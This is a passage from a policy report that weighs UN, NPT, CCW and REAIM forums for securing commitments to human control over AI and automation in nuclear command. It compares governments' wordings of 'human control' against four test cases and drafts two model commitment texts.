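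India's later conduct fits that interpretation. On 19 October 2026 the member of parliament Manish Tewari told the First Committee that India espouses the same principle, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also acknowledged that using AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". India will evidently state the principle in its own words in forums where it is an equal of the five recognised powers. The Conference is therefore a sensible place to seek similar statements from Pakistan and Israel, since no NPT meeting can obtain them. But no other member has to answer such a statement, and the Conference cannot follow it up.

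Members can also discuss a topic in subsidiary bodies, smaller groups that do not negotiate. Belskaya supported resuming these in 2026. A delegation could use one to ask the nuclear-armed states which steps of a launch they reserve for people, but every member would first have to agree to put the topic on the body's agenda.

The UN Disarmament Commission is open to all UN members and meets in New York for about three weeks each spring. It usually works on two subjects at a time for three years and tries to agree on recommendations by consensus, but it has succeeded only occasionally. ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Indian diplomat, Anmol Sher Bedi, listed the Commission's agreed texts on conventional arms, from 1993, 1999 and 2017. He asked why the Commission should repeat this work, unless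 the aim was "to keep the UN disarmament machinery busy". A delegation that raises human control in the Commission is likely to face the same question if it is already pursuing the subject in three other forums.

In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found broad agreement that people must remain in control of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of the actions that must stay under human oversight. Agreed guidelines from the UN Disarmament Commission would be a suitable form for such definitions, and the Commission has few other tasks. Its next three-year cycle should begin in 2027, so the time to propose the subject is before the members settle the new agenda.

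### Why the talks on autonomous weapons are a poor home

Diplomats have discussed human control over weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), focusing on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The convention's scope is an obstacle to a proposal on autonomous nuclear systems, even though the subject is closely related. Its full title, quoted in the CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), refers only to "Certain Conventional Weapons" that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate. On any ordinary reading, this excludes nuclear weapons. The parties could widen the scope only by consensus, and they include every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

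Some cruise missiles and aircraft can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If a future rule barred such a missile from choosing its own targets when it carried a conventional warhead, a government might find it simpler to use the same software for both versions. Any resulting limit on the nuclear version would be a side effect, and the government would not have to explain that version to anyone. The rule would not apply to Poseidon, which is a purely nuclear weapon.

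The talks also illustrate how majority and consensus forums affect each other. In September 2026 the convention's group of government experts ended three years of work. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister then announced that 128 countries had agreed on the text, which defines these weapons.

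In October, 163 states in the First Committee voted for a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). A similar resolution a year earlier received 156 votes in favour, with five against and eight abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

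The CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed that it launch negotiations. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a weaker decision that gives the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

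Participants disagree about how much this achieved. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted a missed opportunity and told governments to find a way to deliver what the 163 states had called for. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports both reactions. The October vote may have helped move the parties from discussion to drafting, but the UN Secretary-General had also set a 2026 deadline for an agreement, and nobody can separate the two influences. The vote did not overcome the objections of Russia and the United States.

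A delegation concerned with nuclear weapons should follow these talks without trying to add to their mandate. Su and colleagues report that the CCW discussions have shaped the nuclear debate through ideas such as accountability and the capacity to intervene, but that applying these to nuclear systems remains contentious. This is partly because the CCW experts think mainly about machines that pick targets on a battlefield, while in a nuclear launch the riskiest machine may be the one used to warn a president that an attack is under way. Asking to include nuclear weapons would also give reluctant governments a new reason to delay when the experts have only two years.

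### The informal exchange and the REAIM summits

The General Assembly created another forum in December 2025, when it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain. It decided to convene informal exchanges in Geneva, where states would discuss a report by the Secretary-General and possible next steps. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

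The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that most of the discussion concerned conventional operations, including the software that American forces used to help find targets in Iran earlier that year. Some participants warned that AI in nuclear command could lead to escalation, and many insisted that people must make decisions about nuclear use. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge. Participants did not agree on any of them, and Russia's representative firmly opposed binding measures.

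An informal exchange requires little of governments, so even states that would never join a negotiation can attend. Delegations can test a phrase there and see who objects before putting it into a formal text. But the exchange produces no commitments, and it continues only as long as the General Assembly renews it. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested in June that governments prepare follow-up steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

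At the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), host governments ask the other governments they invite to endorse a declaration, which those governments can decline but cannot veto. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third, at A Coruña, in February 2026.

The Seoul summit produced the series' one achievement on nuclear weapons. About 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a *Blueprint for Action* with a clause on keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. China attended but did not endorse it. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used the same wording in a joint paper in 2022. The wording then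 appeared in the American draft of a 2023 political declaration on military AI, but is missing from the published version. Such a clause can disappear from one text and reappear in another within a year or so, even when the same government supports both.

At A Coruña, only 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed the declaration, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. The United States and China declined. Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian summary of a Reuters report, describes principles on human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and openness about oversight. It does not mention nuclear weapons, but a short news summary is weak evidence that the clause was dropped, and a delegation should compare the two declarations line by line before saying so in public.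 Support has clearly fallen either way. Officials at the summit described a dilemma in which a government that restrains itself may fall behind rivals that do not.

Before that summit, Su and colleagues recommended REAIM as a place where nuclear-armed and other states could exchange views and align their principles. They also named the working groups of Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an initiative the United States launched in 2019. Kimball is more sceptical of REAIM. He says the summits have done important work but lack American, Russian and Chinese support and cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear command. The result at A Coruña supports his first objection. REAIM is still useful to governments that want to show they accept a principle without waiting for others, as two nuclear-armed states still do there.

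### The ban treaty's call for human control

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. At their first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. They warned that AI and other new technologies in command, control and early warning could raise the risks. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*. The 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty did attend, as did 46 observers, bringing the total to almost 150 of the UN's 193 members.

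The parties to the nuclear ban treaty easily agreed on human control because none of them has a weapon to which the rule would apply. Their call is addressed entirely to governments that were absent. It also appears in a declaration that rejects what it calls "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). France or the United Kingdom could accept a rule on human control without giving up deterrence, but neither they nor allies that rely on American nuclear protection could endorse that declaration.

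Supporters believe the treaty influences even states that reject it. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed out that the United Kingdom had opened an inquiry the week before into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and that France had just widened compensation for victims of its own tests. But both steps concern victims of past tests, and their timing does not show that the conference caused them, so they are weak evidence that the parties could change how a nuclear-armed state runs its command network.

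The treaty meetings are better for organising supporters. Many of the governments there also vote in the First Committee and attend NPT conferences, and they can use the meetings to agree on wording and divide up the work. A delegation that hopes to win over the nuclear-armed states should leave the rejection of deterrence out of the text it takes to them, or they will vote against the whole text and cite that rejection as the reason.

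### The resolution on new weapons of mass destruction

Belarus sponsors a General Assembly resolution on banning new types and systems of weapons of mass destruction. It could be an attractive place to raise autonomous nuclear weapons because almost all states vote for it. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Belarusian Resolution is adopted by the UN GA First Committee* (2017) reports that Belarus submits the resolution every three years and that the First Committee approved it in 2017 by 173 votes to 3, with no abstentions.

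The latest vote took place in the autumn of 2026. *В ООН принята резолюция Беларуси о предотвращении появления новых видов оружия массового уничтожения* (2026), a report by Belarus's state news agency BelTA, quotes the foreign ministry as saying that 177 states voted in favour. The ministry gave no figures for votes against or abstentions. China, Pakistan and Russia were among the resolution's 20 sponsors.

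To use this resolution, a delegation would have to argue that an autonomous nuclear system is either a new type of weapon of mass destruction or a new system of such weapons. The first argument is weak because the UN's working definition, in use since 1948, lists atomic weapons separately from future weapons of comparable destructive effect, and a nuclear warhead with an automatic trigger is still an atomic weapon. The second argument is more plausible for Poseidon, since no country has fielded anything like it. It does not work for Perimeter or for software that advises a president, because neither is itself a weapon.

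Politics makes this route even harder. Russia co-sponsors the resolution and would hardly accept a reading that condemned its own vehicle. Belarus, the main sponsor, voted against the October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons, so it is unlikely to welcome amendments about autonomy. Even if it did, the resolution leaves the subject with the Conference on Disarmament, which reports on it. Belskaya asked the Conference in January 2026 to develop a treaty on new weapons of mass destruction, but that would require consensus, which the Conference has failed to reach on anything else.

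An attempt to rewrite the text could therefore lose some of the resolution's 177 supporters and gain nothing for human control. A delegation can get the modest benefit with less risk by voting in favour when the resolution next comes up, probably in 2029. It can add an explanation of vote, a short statement of its reasons, saying that it regards uncrewed nuclear carriers as new systems. Until then, it can raise the same point in Geneva, where new weapons of mass destruction are on the Conference's traditional agenda.

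### Participation against the decision rule

Nuclear-armed states usually insist on consensus in forums where they help draft the text. A majority can act without their agreement under the ban treaty, which they have not joined, and in the General Assembly, where they can vote no. A rule on human control needs their consent because only they can carry it out. But requiring that consent may lead to no agreement, or to one too general to have any effect.

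The General Assembly votes suggest that states are less willing to support a text the closer it comes to nuclear command. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against all three recent resolutions, which covered AI in nuclear command, military AI in general and autonomous weapons. France and the United Kingdom voted against only the one on nuclear command, which received 118 votes, about 50 fewer than the military AI resolution received the same day. Both governments had already promised to keep human control of their own nuclear weapons, so they were objecting to the text or to the idea that the Assembly should direct them, not to the principle. They are more likely to agree in a forum that lets them state their position in their own words.

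The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that moving a text from a consensus forum to one that votes can get it adopted without bringing it into force. In August 1996 India blocked consensus on the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia and other supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few weeks later by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, including India, ratify it. India has not signed, and Belskaya complained thirty years later that the treaty was still not in force.

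Yet the majority route partly succeeded. Since 1998 only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon, and the test-ban treaty's supporters also got a worldwide network of stations to detect tests. Several powers had stopped testing before the vote, which suggests that the treaty reinforced a restraint they had already chosen. Human control is similar in that the five nuclear-weapon states already describe it as their policy. But a majority text on human control would be harder to enforce than the test ban, because outsiders can detect the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion, while a change in launch software leaves no such trace.

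Some governments try to avoid the trade-off through voluntary endorsement, as at REAIM. No state can veto a voluntary text, and the United States endorsed one in 2024, but it declined to join the next declaration after a change of administration. A voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the endorsing government's policy, and the governments that most need persuading can stay out. Private talks among the five powers also avoid the trade-off, but they exclude the other four nuclear-armed states and all non-nuclear states from the drafting.

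No forum solves this problem, so the choice depends on what a delegation needs at the time. If it wants to show how many governments support human control, a vote in the First Committee can do that within one autumn. The NPT is the better place to seek an undertaking from the nuclear-weapon states themselves, though any of them can strike out a sentence. The main places to reach India, Pakistan and Israel are the Conference on Disarmament and the General Assembly. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, argues for voting despite the opposition. All the nuclear-weapon states opposed resolution 80/23 or abstained, but it still gave governments a platform for further talks on the human role.

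### When to use several forums

Raising a proposal in several forums helps when each forum serves a different purpose. A delegation might test its wording at an informal exchange, put it to a vote in the First Committee and then ask the nuclear-weapon states to accept the same sentence at an NPT meeting. The next NPT Preparatory Committee would normally meet in 2028, so the delegation could use the First Committee session of October 2027 to settle the language and count supporters. Statements in the Conference on Disarmament can meanwhile record the positions of states outside the NPT.

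The plan depends on using the same wording in every forum. If one text requires human control over "decisions" on nuclear use, another over launch and a third over the whole command network, a nuclear-armed state can endorse the weakest and say it has done its part. It can also say in each forum that the subject is being discussed elsewhere. The CCW parties can point out that nuclear weapons are not conventional, and a government in the First Committee can propose waiting for the Conference on Disarmament, which may never start work on the subject.

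Parallel efforts also take up diplomats' time. A small mission may have only one or two diplomats for all of disarmament, and the expert meetings on autonomous weapons alone will occupy them for weeks in 2027 and 2028. Such a mission would probably do best to concentrate on the First Committee and the NPT, and to join statements that larger delegations draft for other meetings. Spreading its work across more forums can also do harm. If a delegation wins a paragraph in a minor declaration but lacks the time to defend it at the next meeting, opponents gain a record of the language being dropped.

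Kimball has proposed a more focused alternative, a standing group of government experts to which nuclear-armed states would regularly report on their AI tools in nuclear command and the safeguards around them. The group could settle definitions and build up knowledge, which no existing forum has time to do. The General Assembly could create it by majority vote even if the opponents of resolution 80/23 objected, but those states could refuse to report, which would leave the group little to examine. Before proposing it, a delegation would need to know that at least some nuclear-armed states would attend. China and India are the obvious governments to ask first because they did not vote against the resolution.

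## Writing the commitment: what the different wordings of "human control" cover

Governments already use at least nine wordings for human control, so a delegation that wants to use the same one in several forums has to choose it carefully. Some cover only the moment when a leader decides, while others extend to the launch crews, the choice of target or the computers that inform the leader. The wordings sound alike, and officials tend to treat them as a single principle.

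### The wordings in use

Several of the wordings below come from official documents: *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), by France, the United Kingdom and the United States; UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025); and the views on military AI that the United Kingdom and Pakistan sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025. The Arms Control Association quotes the American and Chinese statements, including the joint one by Presidents Biden and Xi. The Indian wording comes from News India Times, and the Russian one from Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter that analysed Russia's national report to the NPT conference.

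| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2025 | United Kingdom | "human political control of its nuclear weapons" at all times |
| 2025 | Pakistan | "human control and not replacing human judgment" in decisions on nuclear use |
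| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| December 2025 | General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| By April 2026 | Russia | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | United States | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use |
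| October 2026 | India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" |

France's latest national report refers back to the 2022 wording. The sentence quoted from China's November 2025 white paper does not mention nuclear weapons. Saalman describes this wording, which came a year after China's narrower nuclear statement with Biden, as a return to the broader language China used at the UN in 2021.

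The American wording has also changed. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report promises one "in all cases" but no longer mentions actions. A government could therefore argue that a single analyst somewhere in the chain is enough, whereas the older text requires a person at every critical step. The wording may simply have been shortened, since the Arms Control Association treats the 2026 report as reaffirming the policy.

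Quotations of these texts are not always reliable. The General Assembly attributes the 2022 wording to France and the United Kingdom but omits the United States and the closing words "concerning nuclear weapons employment". The Arms Control Association quotes India's foreign secretary as saying in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In another account of the same speech, he refers only to the decision to use them. Decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could also include where to deploy them and how ready to keep them. A delegation that wants to hold a government to its wording should get the official text first.

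### Four test cases

Definitions of "human control" tend to bring in further undefined words, so it is easier to compare the wordings on concrete cases:

1. In a crisis, a leader switches on an automatic launch system. Hours later its sensors register nuclear explosions, its links to the leadership are dead, and it fires.
2. A president sends an uncrewed carrier to sea with a nuclear warhead. Days later, out of contact, it chooses between several ports by itself.
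3. During an attack, AI software ranks the possible retaliatory strikes, and the president orders the one at the top.
4. An AI warning system reports incoming missiles. A leader with a few minutes to decide believes it and orders a launch.

Governments have not explained how their wordings apply to such cases, so the table gives the most natural reading of the words.

| Wording | Launch after loss of contact | Carrier picks its target | AI ranks the options | Leader trusts an AI alarm |
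|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK, US 2022 | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids only if no person takes part | Forbids only if no person takes part |
| Biden and Xi 2024; India 2026 | Forbids, unless switching on counts as the decision | Unclear | Allows | Allows |
| United Kingdom 2025 | Probably forbids | Probably forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Pakistan 2025 | Forbids | Probably forbids | Allows as an aid | Unclear |
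| China 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Allows | Allows |
| Resolution 80/23 | Probably forbids | Unclear | Allows under oversight | Allows under oversight |
| Russia 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Allows | Allows |
| United States 2026 | Forbids | Probably forbids | Forbids only if no person takes part | Forbids only if no person takes part |

Wordings that mention only the decision leave a gap for automatic launch. A government could say that its leader made the decision when switching the system on, and that the machine only carried out a conditional order. Including the word "executing" closes this gap, because a person must then carry out the launch itself. Britain promises political control "at all times", yet the prime minister's sealed letters to submarine commanders are meant for a situation in which no politician is left alive. The British government therefore evidently counts orders given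 in advance as political control.

The first two paragraphs of Resolution 80/23 apply to automatic launch. The second asks for policies under which command systems that integrate AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". That wording describes automatic launch well, but a trigger without AI comes only under the first paragraph, which covers human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems. A government could claim that an on-off switch in the leader's office provides both control and oversight.

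Whether a commitment covers a carrier that picks its own target can depend on when "use" begins. If a president uses a nuclear weapon by launching it, the carrier chooses its target port after the decision, and the Biden-Xi wording does not cover that choice. The 2022 wording does, because choosing the target is plainly critical to executing the decision. The American wording of 2026 probably does too, if "in the loop" keeps the Pentagon's 2012 meaning, under which a person selects the target. Resolution 80/23 is a weak basis for covering this case because it concerns command systems and a carrier is a weapon, although one could argue that a carrier that selects targets has taken over part of the command system's work.

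Only the two wordings that include "informing" affect software that ranks retaliation options, and they don't forbid it. They require some human involvement in preparing the information, and an officer who reads the list before it reaches the president would probably meet that requirement. Kimball wants to go further and rule out AI-assisted software for selecting targets in nuclear war plans or for changing them once a nuclear war has begun. He quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large flows of data. This suggests that AI is spreading fastest at the informing stage, though it doesn't show that software ranks nuclear strikes.

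None of the wordings forbids the last case, where a leader believes a false alarm. A person received the warning, judged it and gave the order, so every requirement of human control is formally met. Pakistan's wording comes nearest, because one could say that the machine in effect replaced the leader's judgement, but nobody could prove that afterwards. Pakistan's paper also accurately warns that people "may overly trust" a machine's recommendations. Resolution 80/23 mentions automation bias too, but describes it as "impacting training data and algorithmic design", which treats a human weakness as a flaw in the software.

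The most relevant promise for this case is about time. In a separate line of their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they had policies to allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The United Kingdom's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) gives an example. British submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, which the report says allows more time for decisions and reduces the risk of escalation by mistake. Diplomats rarely quote either passage in debates about AI, although more time would probably protect better against a false alarm than another sentence about human control.

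### Decision, execution or the whole system

Wording about "the decision" is the easiest to agree on, because China, India and the United States have all used it and it doesn't mention technology. But it also covers the least, and a state with an automatic launch system could endorse it without changing anything.

The wording "informing and executing" covers more and also has a good record. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States included it among the elements of risk reduction that they said the NPT conference "could endorse". Pakistan accepted almost the same words in the declaration of the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI. Neither China nor Russia has adopted them. The weak point is the word "critical", because each government decides for itself which actions are critical and may exclude sorting satellite data.

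The US Congress took a middle course in a defence law for fiscal year 2025, declaring that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This wording does not cover the advice a president receives. But it is strict about the launch itself, because it requires a person to act, and merely failing to stop a countdown is not a positive action.

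Resolution 80/23 applies to whole command, control and communications systems, so no state can exempt part of the network by calling it uncritical. But this breadth also makes the demand hard to interpret, because much of the network already runs automatically. Every nuclear-armed state breaks the rule daily if "control" means approval, and already complies if it means general supervision. France and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution although their own 2022 wording is in some respects stricter, which suggests that listing particular functions may cause fewer difficulties than naming the whole system.

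### Control, oversight or judgement

"Oversight" alone would permit an automatic launch with a person on the loop. The General Assembly paired it with "control", which helps, but a delegation that drops "control" in a late compromise loses most of the protection. "Involvement" can mean as little as a person loading the data.

"Judgement" concerns the quality of a decision and suits the case of a rushed leader better than "control" does, but it is harder to check. Saalman observes that the United States speaks of "human control" over nuclear weapons but only of "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional ones. She adds that this may complicate matters for platforms that can carry either kind of warhead. If such a missile has software that selects targets, its owner can ask for the looser "judgement" standard until the missile carries a nuclear warhead.

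China's white paper also refers to people taking "the ultimate responsibility". Being responsible for an act means answering for it. A minister can accept full responsibility for a machine that launched by itself, so this wording does not exclude any of the four cases.

Translation adds a further difficulty, because UN texts exist in six official languages. Strategic Simplicity quotes an English version of Russia's report in which the political and military leadership exercises "strict control", while the machine translation used by the Arms Control Association says "strict oversight". The Russian word *kontrol* can mean either, so Moscow could sign a text on "control" and understand it as supervision. A sentence that names an act, such as "a human being must authorise each launch", keeps its meaning in translation better than an abstract noun.

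### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia has opposed the vocabulary of human control for years. It rejected "meaningful human control" in its 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, and a year later it also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and words such as "predictability" and "explainability". It wrote that such categories "have no general relation to law" and only politicise the discussion. In a working paper for the informal exchange in Geneva, Russia (2026) argued that it would be premature to start discussing restrictions until states had agreed on a "basic language", including a definition of AI. It also asked who determines whether a state is using AI responsibly, and by what criteria.

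These papers concern military AI in general and do not discuss nuclear weapons, but the question about criteria is fair. "Meaningful" emphasizes "human control" but doesn't specify what an engineer should build, and a state accused of breaking a rule with this wording could always say it considered its control meaningful.

One answer is to leave the adjective out. Russia calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", and in its NPT report it describes "decisive human involvement and judgment" as an "absolute constant" in the face of technological progress. Russia would find it awkward to call "involvement" and "judgment" too vague for an agreed text after using both to describe its own nuclear forces. But it could still reply that a national description is different from an international rule.

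Russia interprets the unqualified phrase "human control" broadly. It says that states choose the forms of control themselves and may use means "other than direct control". The forms it lists include limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of operation, reliability, testing, trained operators, supervision of production and disposal, and the ability to intervene and switch the system off. By this standard, a delivery vehicle that chooses its target from a fixed list of naval bases would count as under human control. A delegation that accepts the unqualified phrase to avoid an argument may therefore get agreement on very little.

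Another answer is that Russia has already accepted a general principle without a full set of definitions. SIPRI notes that the experts who discuss autonomous weapons agreed by consensus that states must retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and Russia says its legislation fully reflects the guiding principles of 2019. International law can also work with undefined terms. The NPT, for example, bans the spread of nuclear weapons without defining them. This answer is only partly convincing, because states broadly agreed in 1968 on what a nuclear weapon was, and there is less agreement on what counts as control of a software system.

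It is probably better to write a rule that avoids the disputed terms. "No nuclear weapon will be launched unless a human being orders that launch" requires no definition of AI, autonomy or meaningful control. Russia could still object to the rule's substance, but not to its vocabulary. If Russia insists on definitions, a delegation can agree to work on them in the UN Disarmament Commission, which the Russian paper calls "ideally suited" to a dialogue on military AI. The British paper also calls for "universally agreed terminology". This work should run alongside a commitment, because the Commission decides by consensus and Russia could delay agreement on the definitions indefinitely.

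### Demanding, urging and undertaking

The General Assembly "demands" human control in the first paragraph of resolution 80/23 and "urges" national policies in the second. Although "demands" is the stronger verb, Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations whatever verb they use. The first paragraph also demands only that control "is maintained" and doesn't specify who must maintain it.

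The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states "that have not yet done so" to publish policies. All five have now made some public statement on human control, so each can claim to have done this. The word "operationalizing" in the same paragraph is more useful because it means governments should put the principle into practice. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states are not holding any talks on how to do this.

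The subject of the verb matters more. In 2022 three governments wrote "we will maintain", which is a promise about their own conduct. Biden and Xi affirmed "the need" for human control, which is a little weaker than promising it. Russia's "ensures" describes what it says it already does. India "espouses" a principle about what "should" happen. In an NPT outcome document, "the nuclear-weapon states undertake" would be stronger than "the conference demands", even though it sounds milder. The 2000 document set a precedent with an "unequivocal undertaking" by those states to eliminate their arsenals. If they refuse, "reaffirm" is a fallback that records earlier pledges and commits nobody to anything new.

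### Five states or nine

The second paragraph of resolution 80/23 addresses "nuclear-weapon States", a term that arguably excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The first paragraph names no states and can apply to all nine nuclear-armed states. Pakistan supports the principle of human control and urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it, but the usual meaning of that term excludes Pakistan itself.

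Most NPT parties do not want to give the other four nuclear-armed states a status that the treaty denies them. The phrase "states possessing nuclear weapons" avoids this because it describes a fact without conferring status, and the French, British and American paper of 2022 uses it. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty addressed all nuclear-armed countries in their December 2026 call.

An NPT conference can record an undertaking by the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, but it can only call on other nuclear-armed states to make one. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could not promise to keep "its" weapons under human control without admitting that they exist. A sentence such as "only human beings may decide to use a nuclear weapon" does not require that admission, and it would also apply to any state that acquired nuclear weapons later.

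### Existing and future systems

"Maintain", "retain" and "remain", which appear in most of the wordings, imply that humans already control existing systems, including any automatic functions that Perimeter may still have. Governments can easily accept these words because doing so admits no fault. A delegation that cannot prove what Perimeter does is unlikely to get an accusation into an agreed text, but it can leave out "maintain" and write that a human being "must authorise" each launch, which applies equally to old and new systems.

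Russia also opposes putting "existing highly automated military systems" into a special category for immediate bans. Banning only future systems would avoid this objection, but it would leave out the oldest and least documented systems and invite disputes over whether an upgraded system counts as new. A text limited to AI would also leave out older systems that don't use it. Adding "whatever technology they use" would fix this.

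The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears in all three substantive paragraphs of resolution 80/23. It addresses the concern that rules for the safe handling of nuclear weapons imply that states may keep them. The nuclear-weapon states give up little by accepting the phrase, since their own papers already name elimination as an ultimate goal. Without it, some of the strongest supporters of disarmament might refuse to join.

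### A model text

The two versions below are the author's illustration, and no government has proposed either of them. The minimal version is meant for an NPT outcome document that all five nuclear-weapon states could accept:

> The nuclear-weapon States affirm that, pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons, only human beings will decide to use them, and that no automated system will make that decision in place of a human being.

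This wording combines ideas that the United States, China, India and Pakistan have already endorsed in their own words. It forbids a computer from starting a nuclear war on its own. It does not cover a delivery vehicle that picks its own target, a ranked list of options or a hasty response to an alarm. It also leaves open whether a leader who switches on an automatic system has already decided to launch, so it would not clearly rule out Perimeter. It does not apply to the other four nuclear-armed states. Its main value would be as a first sentence agreed by the five, which a later conference could build on.

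The stronger version names functions:

> Until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated, the nuclear-weapon States make the following commitments, whatever technology they use, and call on all other States possessing nuclear weapons to do the same. A human being will authorise each launch after the event that prompts it. No automated system will transfer the authority to launch. No weapon will choose its own target after release. No automated system will rank or recommend nuclear strikes to decision-makers. Trained staff will confirm any automated warning of attack through an independent source before leaders act on it.

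This wording covers all four cases, and its clause on transferring authority also covers a version of Perimeter that hands the launch decision to a duty officer. The wording does not cover ordinary ballistic missiles. British submarine commanders could keep their sealed letters, since one person delegated the authority and another would order the launch after an attack.

This wording gives up most of the chance of consensus. Russia would probably read the clause on targets as aimed at Poseidon, and the clause on ranking could cover planning software that the United States already uses. Waiting for ground radars to confirm an attack independently uses up about a third of an intercontinental missile's flight. A government that wants to be able to fire before the missiles land may not accept that delay as a rule, even if its officers normally wait anyway. The confirmation clause also does not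 protect a leader whose second source is wrong too.

The clauses can stand separately, so a delegation can trade them one at a time. The ban on ranking is the first to give up, because it is the hardest to define and outsiders could not check whether a state complied. The delegation could instead ask for "human control and involvement" in informing decisions, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States accepted in 2022. The requirement that a human authorise each launch after the event that prompts it should be the last clause given up, because without it the text would allow the automatic launch that the effort is meant to prevent.

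## Taking the proposal through an NPT Review Conference: the attempt of 2026

Proposed wording has to go through seven stages before it can become part of an NPT outcome document. A delegation submits it in a working paper, argues for it at a Preparatory Committee, repeats it in the general debate of the Review Conference and defends it in Main Committee I, which deals with disarmament. The conference president then writes a draft, revises it as delegations comment, and decides whether to put the last version forward for adoption. In 2026 a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons was in the president's first three drafts but not in the fourth, which he circulated the day before the conference ended without agreement.

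The subject had not come this far before. Williams (2024), in *The Nuclear Order and Emerging Technologies*, counted 27 references to "technology" in the failed 2022 draft, only one of which concerned the risk of nuclear use or the effect on disarmament. In that sentence, which did not mention human control, the nuclear-weapon states would have promised to understand and reduce their vulnerability to new technologies.

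### Working papers and the Preparatory Committee

Submitting a working paper takes a delegation little effort. Any party or group of parties can submit one, and no one else has to agree to it. Other delegations can then quote it, and a chair looking for middle ground can use its text. It helps to write the proposal as finished text. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published a working paper for the 2026 conference whose paragraphs are already worded like an outcome document, with openings such as "The Conference note with concern".

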